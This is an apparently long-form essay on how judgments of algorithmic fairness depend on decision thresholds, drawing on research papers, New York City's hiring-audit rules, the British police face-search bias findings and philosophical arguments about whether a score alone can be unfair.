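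*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies the case where places are very scarce and a model has better information about one group than another. More information allows the model to make more extreme predictions. In the paper's simulation, predictions vary more in one group, and that group gets most of the places when there is room for only 1% of the population. The spreads in the court example would have a similar effect. If two equally large groups have the same average score but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a cutoff at the average selects half of each group, but if the cutoff selects only the top 1% overall, about 95% of those selected come from the second group.

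Equalizing true positive rates can then greatly reduce the number of people who benefit. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in each group would benefit from a program with 50 places. In group A, the model can identify 50 people who each have a 90% chance of benefiting, while in group B everyone has a 10% chance. If all the places go to those 50 people, 45 of them will benefit. Equal true positive rates require giving 5 places to group A and 45 to group B, so only 9 people will benefit.

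Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore propose counting only the people in each group whom the program could have reached if that group had received every place. That is 45 people in group A and 5 in group B. To reach the same share of these people in each group, the program gives each group 25 places, and about 25 people benefit. By this definition, an auditor needs to know the number of places to say what would be fair.

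*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines advising capacity using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programs, and advisors contact those it rates as unlikely to finish. Since the college cannot change the vendor's model, the researchers built a replica and tested adjustments to its output. With thresholds near 0.5, the replica flagged roughly 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, about as many as advisors can contact. It flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students.

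One method tuned a single threshold to make these rates more equal. The best thresholds lay between 0.39 and 0.46, and the share of domestic students flagged fell only to 21%. With the lower threshold, advisors would also miss 50% of the domestic students who went on to fail or leave, up from 44%. Another method set separate thresholds so that about half of each group was flagged. Among students who went on to fail or leave, advisors would then miss only 16% of domestic students and 9% of international students, but they would have at least twice as many students to contact as they can manage. McConvey and colleagues warn that the exact error rates come from their replica and may not hold for a real vendor's system. The problem of capacity should be more general, because a college with enough advisors for only a quarter of its students can't contact half of them.

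### Costs and rankings

Even for a college with room for everyone, 0.5 is the best threshold only if rejecting a capable applicant is as bad as admitting one who will fail. If rejecting the capable applicant is about 2.6 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.28. In case B, a capable minority applicant then has nearly four fifths of a capable majority applicant's chance of admission. If admitting someone who will fail is 2.6 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.72, and the capable minority applicant has less than a quarter of the capable majority applicant's chance. Colleges that weigh the two errors differently could sensibly use either threshold, and an audit at 0.5 would not show how the model treats applicants at either one.

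Some researchers have begun to include the consequences of decisions in their audits. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* evaluates two versions of UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in children. It compares true positive rates and the expected utility of decisions between racial groups, and counts how many decisions in each group change from one version to the other. This count matters because a change in the predictions affects a child's treatment only if it changes a decision.

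Many employers have no fixed cutoff. One recruiter may interview applicants from the top of a ranking until she fills the job, while another may read the score and the application and decide for herself. To audit the first recruiter, an auditor could use the general standard that Marshall Jones proposed in 1973, which compares a group's share of the top n people for every n. To audit the second, the auditor would have to study the recruiter's decisions as well as the scores.

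*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests language models that score CVs. Nearly all of its measures use the scores or the ranking, but one labels a CV as fit for the job if it scores at least 50 and counts how often that label changes when the same model scores the same CVs again. Since 50 is only the midpoint of the scale, the researchers repeated the count at every whole-number cutoff from 5 to 95. GPT-6 Luna had the least stable labels at all 91 cutoffs, so that finding did not depend on the default. The share of labels that changed did vary with the cutoff, reaching 6% for GPT-6 Luna, and was highest where many CVs scored close to the cutoff. This experiment measures consistency between runs, so it cannot show whether differences between groups would be equally robust to the choice of cutoff.

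### Whether a repair lasts

A model that is fair at a threshold of 0.5 may not stay fair when someone moves the threshold. In the earlier example with three possible scores, the lender approved 80% of the people who would repay in each group at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, it would approve only people who score 0.8, who make up 20% of those who would repay in group A and 60% in group B.

Some recent experiments are more encouraging. *CAFP* (2026) adjusts a finished model by averaging its predictions over counterfactual versions of each person, and tests this method at 25 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on three datasets with three kinds of model. In nearly all cases the method reduced the difference in selection rates without much loss of accuracy, and on a widely used set of American census records it did so at every threshold tested. But the difference always shrinks toward zero when a threshold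 selects almost everyone or almost no one. The ratio of selection rates would have been a harder test at high thresholds because, as case B shows, it can be at its worst where the difference is tiny.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports results at nine thresholds for a method that adds a fairness penalty during training. On the census records, the method did at least as well as ordinary training at every threshold by the paper's measure of unfairness. On the COMPAS data it did better at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9, and on the German credit records it made almost no difference, because there was little disparity to reduce. The researchers retrained the model for each threshold, so the results show that the method can work at many thresholds, but not that a model trained for 0.5 will remain fair at 0.3.

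The retraining also makes it harder to separate a model from its use. The fairness penalty depends on the threshold, so training with a different threshold produces a model with different probabilities. On the COMPAS data, the accuracy of those probabilities changed noticeably from one threshold to another. A lender that buys such a model and sets its own threshold uses probabilities that the developer trained for a different threshold.

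The alternative, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to leave the scores alone and choose a threshold for each group. Researchers then published hundreds of papers claiming to improve on this method, usually by changing the training data or procedure. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt tested those claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from an American census survey. They measured each model's accuracy and its largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates.

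Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair because they started from models of different quality and required the simple method, which sets a threshold for each group, to make error rates exactly equal while letting its competitors leave a gap. They therefore took each model trained to be fair and chose new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This step, which they called "unprocessing", showed how good the underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and set its thresholds to allow different sizes of gap. At every size, it matched or beat all the other models they had trained.

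Much of the research on equal error rates since 2016 had therefore built into models what users could have achieved by choosing thresholds. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text. They also avoided the COMPAS data, which they considered badly flawed, and the German credit data, which consist of 1,000 records from the 1970s. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses both datasets. Cruz and Hardt's result is also of little help to American employers, who are not allowed to use separate cutoffs for different groups.

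### When one threshold is enough

In some cases a single check reveals nearly everything. In case B, the college can equalize true positive rates at the default by lowering the minority's cutoff from 0 to −0.82. The same reduction works almost as well at the other four cutoffs:

| Majority's cutoff | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's cutoff | −2.82 | −1.82 | −0.82 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
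| Minority's true positive rate | 99.6% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority's true positive rate | 99.6% | 93.7% | 66.7% | 25.5% | 4.1% |

This works because capable applicants' scores have nearly the same distribution in both groups, except that the minority's scores are about 0.82 lower. An auditor who knew this could measure the gap at the default threshold and calculate the gap at other thresholds. In the court example, the two distributions have different spreads, so no single adjustment would equalize the false positive rates at every cutoff. An auditor has to look at the whole distribution, or at least at several thresholds, to tell which case applies.

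### ROC curves

An ROC curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for every threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody reaches the threshold, to (1, 1), where everybody does. If the scores are random, the curve is a straight diagonal. The better the scores separate people who would succeed from people who would fail, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner and the larger the area under it (the AUC).

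In case B, the test is about equally accurate within each group. The AUCs are about 0.73 for the majority and 0.74 for the minority, and the two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other. But the curves do not show which cutoff produced each point. The majority's curve passes through (0.33, 0.67) at a cutoff of 0, while the minority's passes through nearly the same point, (0.32, 0.67), at a cutoff of −0.82. A reader therefore cannot see from the curves that a single cutoff of 0 admits 67% of capable majority applicants and 32% of capable minority applicants.

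xAUC, a measure that Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed in 2019, does detect this by comparing people across groups. Pfohl and colleagues made such comparisons with clinical models. In case B, a majority applicant who would succeed has about a 90% chance of outscoring a minority applicant who would fail. A minority applicant who would succeed has only about a 50% chance of outscoring a majority applicant who would fail, no better than if the scores were random.

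The AUC has another weakness when the curves cross. Suppose group A's curve is 10 points higher than group B's over the left half of the graph and 10 points lower over the right half. The areas are equal, although the groups fare differently at almost every threshold. Education researchers often use ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area) to avoid this. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems (2022)* gives the formula as ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx, where ROC₁(x) and ROC₂(x) are the heights of the two groups' curves at a false positive rate of x. Since the formula ignores the sign of the difference, the two halves of the example add up to 0.1 instead of canceling. In case B, where the curves nearly coincide, ABROCA would be close to zero.

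Ignoring the sign also means that random variation can only make ABROCA larger. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with identical true curves and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 people, 95% of the results were above roughly 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that an unbiased model was biased. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test to guard against this mistake.

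A critic can also object that all these areas average over thresholds that nobody would use. When the college in case B fills its 100 places with one cutoff, it admits about 12% of the majority applicants who would fail and a smaller share of the minority applicants who would fail. Only the leftmost eighth of the graph matters to this college. If one group's curve were 20 points lower in that eighth and the same as the other group's elsewhere, ABROCA would be less than 0.03, no more than Borchers and Baker typically found by chance with 1,000 people. An auditor can restrict the comparison to plausible thresholds, but she then has to find out which ones the model's users would consider plausible.

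### A median written into law

New York City has written a default threshold into its rules for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) specifies the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. Either way, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths comparison. Employers must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools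 (Updated)*.

An auditor can calculate the median without knowing any employer's cutoff and use it to compare different tools on the same basis. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If the applicants in case B were applying for jobs, the median of all 500 scores would be about −0.18. About 21% of the minority and 57% of the majority score higher, so the published ratio would be 0.36. At the cutoff that fills the 100 places, the ratio of selection rates is less than 0.2. For an employer that set its cutoff at −2, the ratio would be 0.86, far higher than the published figure.

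The result also depends on how the vendor designs the tool. If the tool reports scores and leaves the decision to the employer, the auditor uses the median and gets 0.36. If it applies the cutoff of 0.71 itself and reports only who passed, she uses the selection rates and gets the lower figure. A vendor could therefore improve its published ratio by removing the cutoff from the software, even if employers still selected the same people.

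Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, warned the city in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading when scores have two peaks. Suppose half of the men score 30 and half score 90, while half of the women score 45 and half score 55. With equal numbers of men and women, the median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the published ratio is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 80 will interview half of the men and none of the women.

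The rule also lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. A company that interviews one applicant in fifty and a company that interviews nearly everyone can then publish the same ratio, based on a median score that may not be typical of either company's applicants.

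## One police face-search algorithm at two thresholds

In September 2024 British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for a face-search system because the system was biased, then reversed the order a month later. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has since published the system's error rates for each group at five thresholds, so outsiders can estimate how the reversal affected those rates.

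### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. Officers run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. An officer submits a *probe image* of an unknown person, such as a frame from a security camera. An algorithm made by the company Cognitec compares the face with those in the database, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns a list of candidates that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number. A trained operator then looks at the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who should find other evidence before acting.

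Here the score R is the similarity of two faces, and the criterion Y is whether they belong to the same person.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures accuracy with two rates, which count searches instead of people:

- The *true positive identification rate* is the share of searches that return the right photograph, among searches for someone who is in the database.
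- The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches that return any candidate at all, among searches for someone who is not in the database.

Without a threshold, the second rate would be 100%, because the search would always return the most similar face in the database. The rate also rises with the size of the database, since each extra photograph could be a lookalike.

### The laboratory's test

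The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The photographs ranged from police-style portraits to selfies. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

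With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. A true positive here means the right photograph was one of the top two candidates.

| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
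| False positive rate, black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| True positive rate, white | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| True positive rate, Asian | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| True positive rate, black | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the errors for black volunteers involved women, whose false positive rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed 13% of the black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones, compared with about 1% of each group at 0.8.

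Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore replaces a disparity in false positives with one in missed matches, and these errors can harm different people. A false positive can make an innocent person a suspect. A missed match may spare a guilty person, but it can also hurt the victim of a crime that the police fail to solve, or the family of a missing person they fail to identify. At 0.85 both disparities were small, and the laboratory thought the differences in false positives too slight to test for statistical significance. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise.

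The size of the disparity again depends on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate was 71.6% for black women and 14.9% for white women, a gap of 57 points and a ratio of about 5. At 0.8, the gap was only 10 points, but the ratio was close to 100. That ratio is very imprecise, because the rate for white women was 0.1% and its standard error was also 0.1%.

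The database that police search is about 100 times as large as the test database. In its other tests, the laboratory uses the rule of thumb that a low false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs. By that rule, the 0.04% for white volunteers at a threshold of 0.8 would become about 4%. The rates for the other groups would be too high for the rule to apply. Even a threshold of 0.9 might produce some false positives. The police database also presumably contains a larger share of white men, which would give them more lookalikes and might narrow the gap.

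The table groups searches by the person in the probe image, but the National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match harms a similar-looking person in the database. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that if probe images followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, white men would be 69% of the people searched for and black women 1%. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would be 29% of the top-ranked false candidates and black women 9%. With no threshold, the shares would be 47% and 4%. The threshold moves the shares of false candidates further from the shares of searches, although it also makes false candidates much rarer for everyone.

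The laboratory calls a system equitable if the groups' error rates are the same, differ by no more than chance could explain, or differ in a way that is inconsequential for the people affected "in the operational setting". That setting includes the threshold and the database, so this criterion applies to the algorithm's use. But it covers only part of that use, because the laboratory excluded the officers' review of candidates from its evaluation.

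### What the police did

Police chiefs had already learned in September 2024, from a review by the laboratory, that the system was more likely to suggest incorrect matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

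These figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches. But a blurred face from a security camera will usually score lower than a volunteer's portrait, so the police may have lost a much larger share. It is also possible that most of the lost matches were false leads, in which case losing them was a benefit. To find out, the council would have had to follow up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

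The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police were using. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches when there is one to find. In the laboratory's results, true positive rates that high occur only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where at least 5.5% of searches for black volunteers produced a false candidate. If the police use a threshold in that range, the Home Office's statement that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" is hard to accept, because those circumstances would include the normal setting.

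The Home Office's main reply was that people make the decisions and treat search results as intelligence, not evidence. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. Human review can reduce the harm without reducing the disparity. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches that lead to a mistaken investigation would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for black women and from 0.1% to 0.005% for white women, but the rate for black women would still be about 100 times as high.

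The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's account of the November 2026 inspection report, gives reasons to doubt the human safeguard. Some investigators did not know that the results were only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. Users also submitted photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

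Outside oversight had also been weak. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, more than a year after police chiefs did. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

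The Home Office also responded by buying a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. It planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. The inspectors' finding suggests that forces were still using the old algorithm at the time of the inspection, and it is unclear whether they have switched since.

### Other algorithms, similar faces

The laboratory has tested three other algorithms with largely the same volunteers and custody photographs. Two of the tests mainly support the view that fairness depends on the use. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NeoFace, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. At the software's default threshold of 0.6, Mansfield found no statistically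 significant difference between men and women or between ethnic groups in either error rate, although the true positive rate was lower for younger people. At 0.56, the system falsely matched 22 black volunteers, 8 Asian volunteers and 3 white ones, a significant imbalance that an audit at the default alone would have missed. The default result is weak evidence of equality, because at most seven volunteers were falsely matched at that threshold.

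The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows that a verdict can change even if the threshold does not. At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups in false alerts were significant, and black women had the highest rate. The laboratory considered these differences acceptable if every group's rate stayed below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), a limit suggested in national police guidance. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it expected a rate of 0.267% for black women and judged the system inequitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expected 0.027% and judged the system equitable. This criterion limits each group's rate but not the disparity between groups. A critic could object that the shorter watchlist reduces every group's rate by the same factor, so black women are still much more likely than others to be stopped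 by mistake.

The algorithm that replaced Cognitec's provides the best evidence for the opposing view. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches as the Cognitec test. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored more than 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group. (The two companies use different scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.) With Cognitec's algorithm, the scores of correct and false matches overlap, so police have to trade one kind of error for the other.

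Idemia's algorithm was also less unequal when the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where they make false matches about equally often.

| False positive rate | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

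The differences between groups were statistically significant for Cognitec but not for Idemia. The faces and the task were the same for both, so most of the disparity at this error rate must come from Cognitec's algorithm. A police chief who chose the threshold badly would do less harm to black women with Idemia's algorithm than with Cognitec's.

The same is not true of missed matches. When the laboratory set Idemia's threshold high enough to miss 10% of the people in the database, the true positive rate was 95% for Asian volunteers, 90% for white ones and 85% for black ones, much like Cognitec's at 0.9. Idemia's advantage here is that the police don't need so high a threshold, at least with photographs as good as these. With blurred images and 19 million faces, the scores of its correct and false matches might overlap too, and someone would again have to choose which errors to accept.

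The Home Office has described the new algorithm both ways. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", as if that were a property of the algorithm. The Home Office's published summary says more cautiously that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The laboratory's results support only the second statement, because they showed significant differences between age groups at a threshold of 2,010 and between ethnic groups at 7,727.

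## Arguments over whether a score alone can be unfair

When the Home Office called its new face-search algorithm unbiased, it spoke as if an algorithm could be fair or unfair before anyone chose a threshold. Scantamburlo and colleagues deny this, writing that "the prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness". They do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Fairness is only about how someone treats people.
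2. A score by itself does not treat anyone in any way.
3. People can use the same score fairly or unfairly.
4. So only uses are fair or unfair.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 would not be enough on its own, because a score that people can use well or badly might also be unfair in itself.

### Can a belief be unfair?

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think we can wrong people merely by what we believe about them, which they call *doxastic* wronging. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, recalls that in 1995 the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman gave him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose she had said nothing and only thought that he was probably a waiter, because most of the black men there were staff. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that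 such a belief can wrong a person even if it is rational.

Scantamburlo and colleagues set this debate aside and treat an unjust belief like a decision rule in someone's mind. This keeps the premise by counting belief as a way of treating people. It also implies, though they do not discuss this, that a judge who sees a score of 0.7 and believes the defendant is 70% likely to reoffend has used the score, even though nobody has set a cutoff.

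Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model can be unjust whatever anyone does with it. This goes further than the claim that beliefs can wrong people, since a model has no beliefs and any doxastic wrong would seem to belong to the person who trusts it. By their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of patients correctly in an advantaged group and 80% in a disadvantaged one, and better training data would change these figures to 94% and 90%. The existing model is unjust by this principle, even if no doctor has used it yet. If the gap has an innocent statistical cause, they consider it less serious or not unjust at all.

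Lazar and Stone argue that sensors, censuses and medical research already work better for people who are better off, and that this results from injustice and helps sustain it. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the default. They also think the injustice is greater if a powerful organization endorses the model.

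This is a good reason to criticize a model before anyone uses it, but it does not make the injustice a property of the score alone. The same model could be just in one country and unjust in another where the group it serves badly has suffered more. A defender of the use position could also reply that Lazar and Stone are condemning the makers' neglect of a group, which is a way of treating people.

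That reply works less well against *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025), which describes two systems that send police patrols to the same neighborhoods. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other waits for a report of a violent crime, then scans footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both systems' mistakes fall mostly on minority residents, but the forecasts seem less fair. Loi and colleagues point out that the forecasts would still seem less fair if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on them, so that the two systems had equal false positive rates.

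They attribute the difference to the evidence behind the scores. In a society without segregation and disinvestment, cameras would still show who committed a crime, but past crime would mostly stop predicting where the next one will happen. They argue that Lazar and Stone's principle cannot explain the difference, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

Loi and colleagues argue that the real difference between the two systems is not in their use, even though one responds to a crime and the other sends police in advance. They say it seems reasonable to send officers in advance to a busy station, where crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just society. An investigator can apply their test to the evidence without knowing the cutoff. But they ask for more caution when the police intend to punish or restrain people, so how much failing the test matters does depend on the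 use.

### Does a score treat anyone?

The second premise is hard to deny if taken literally, because a number stored in a database does not by itself affect anyone. But a score can affect people without anyone selecting or rejecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes algorithms that allocate things from those that provide information, such as search engines. Scantamburlo and colleagues limit their argument to decisions that someone makes about other people, and say it does not apply directly when a system gives its predictions to people deciding for themselves.

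Suppose a website tells pupils how likely they are to complete an engineering degree, and its estimates for girls are 10 percentage points too low. Some girls see their scores and do not apply, although no college has rejected them and there is no cutoff. Showing a pupil her score is still a use of it, so the example is consistent with the view that only uses can be unfair. But an auditor could find this unfairness by checking calibration within groups, which is a test-level criterion. Someone can therefore hold that view without believing that an auditor always needs a cutoff to find unfairness.

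### A wrong answer key

The third premise is true, as the cutoffs in Cole's case B illustrate, but it shows less than it seems to, for a reason Scantamburlo and colleagues do not consider. Suppose a test has an English and a French version, each scored out of 100, and a clerk enters the wrong answers to five questions in the French key. French speakers who answer those questions correctly lose 5 points. A college with a cutoff of 20 rejects almost nobody because of the mistake, while one with a cutoff of 80 rejects several able applicants. A school that offers free lessons to everyone who scores below 50 gives a few French speakers help they would not otherwise have received.

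The effects range from harm to benefit, but every use relies on scores with the same five errors. Anyone can find these errors by checking the answer key, without knowing what the scores are for. Lowering the cutoff for French speakers by 5 points would be a poor remedy because it would also help applicants who would have missed those questions anyway.

Scantamburlo and colleagues could reply that the key is inaccurate, not unfair, and that the unfairness begins when a college acts on the scores. They do say that we can judge a prediction only by how well it predicts. This usage is consistent, but it still allows that the score may cause an unfair decision and that correcting the score may be the only proper remedy.

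### Hellman on belief and action

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) supports the use position by separating what we should believe from what we should do, which depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby who was in a house with a bat has caught rabies, but still recommend the shots because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime, but should find him liable if Bill sues.

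Hellman applies this to the dispute over COMPAS. If a high-risk label is equally reliable for every group, and so is a low-risk label, a judge knows how much to believe them. Hellman calls this equal predictive value and thinks it a poor measure of fairness, since fairness usually concerns action. Error rates matter more for action because they show which mistakes fall on whom. She illustrates the difference with an exam:

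| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, grade A | 60 | 16 |
| Unprepared, grade A | 20 | 5 |
| Prepared, grade C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, grade C | 14 | 57 |

Among both women and men, about 75% of students who get an A are prepared, and just over 70% of those who get a C are unprepared. But 91% of prepared women get an A, compared with 42% of prepared men. Among unprepared students, 59% of women and 8% of men get an A.

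Hellman does not conclude that this exam is unfair, because the balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how many prepared students each group contains. She treats an imbalance as a reason to investigate, especially if the group has suffered discrimination. The data may be wrong, as when arrests reflect where the police patrol. They may also be accurate but carry an old injustice forward, as when bad schools drive people to leave early and a parole board then counts their lack of education against them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Loi and colleagues object that the concept is too broad to distinguish their two policing systems, because the cameras also expose people in deprived neighborhoods to further harm.

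Hellman's division also differs from the one between a test and its use. Both of her measures need a cutoff, which in the exam is the boundary between an A and a C. Calibration is the closest measure that doesn't need a cutoff. It concerns belief, but a failure of calibration can lead directly to unequal treatment, as in Cole's case A. Hellman accepts this possibility, since she grants that unequal accuracy can be unfair, depending on whom the errors hurt.

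### Hedden's coins

Hedden thinks an algorithm can be perfectly fair even if people use its predictions in terrible ways. He describes an algorithm that he thinks nobody could call unfair, and uses it to find out which statistical criteria a fair algorithm has to meet.

Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the room.

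In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
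| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated within both rooms and the base rates are equal, but the other ten criteria that Hedden considers all fail, because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups may be necessary, because without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups.

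Hedden keeps the threshold at 0.5, but moving it changes the decisions, and even which room does worse, while every score still matches its coin. At 0.7, the algorithm identifies 90% of the people in room A who will get heads and none of those in room B. At 0.3, it identifies 90% of those in room A and all of those in room B.

A supporter of the use position might object that the example proves nothing, because its predictions do not affect anybody. Hedden gives three answers. First, anyone who makes this objection already agrees that the algorithm is fair. Second, some beliefs seem objectionable even when nobody acts on them. Third, we could reward or penalize people according to the predictions about them without treating anyone differently because of their room.

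Lazar and Stone dispute the last answer. They think the unequal results start to look unfair once people play repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and more so if one group already suffers systematic injustice. In their view, Hedden's example leaves out the conditions that make such differences unjust. Hedden admits that race, unlike a room number, is a basis of oppression and affects people's lives, but he maintains that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary.

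Both claims can be true, since a criterion that does not matter in the coin example may matter in an unequal society. A paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes takes roughly this position. It accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most systems in use today and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

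Calibration is also a flawed criterion of fairness, because whether a score meets it depends on which groups we check. Suppose 400 people all score 0.5, with 100 men and 100 women in each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 70% of the women and 30% of the men succeed, and in group B the figures are reversed. The score is calibrated for both ethnic groups and both sexes, since half of each succeed, but it underrates the women in group A and the men in group B. If we require calibration within every combination of groups to which a person belongs, we eventually reach groups of one, where only a perfect prediction is calibrated.

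Hedden does not think calibration is enough for fairness, which may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership. He shows that the two requirements can conflict. If the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B had a 30% chance, an algorithm would have to use the room to be calibrated. Hedden is inclined to allow this.

### Who is responsible

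People may also choose between the two positions based on who could avoid blame under each. If only uses can be unfair, the test's maker, who controls the score, can blame the user who sets the cutoff. The user can blame the maker if only tests can be unfair.

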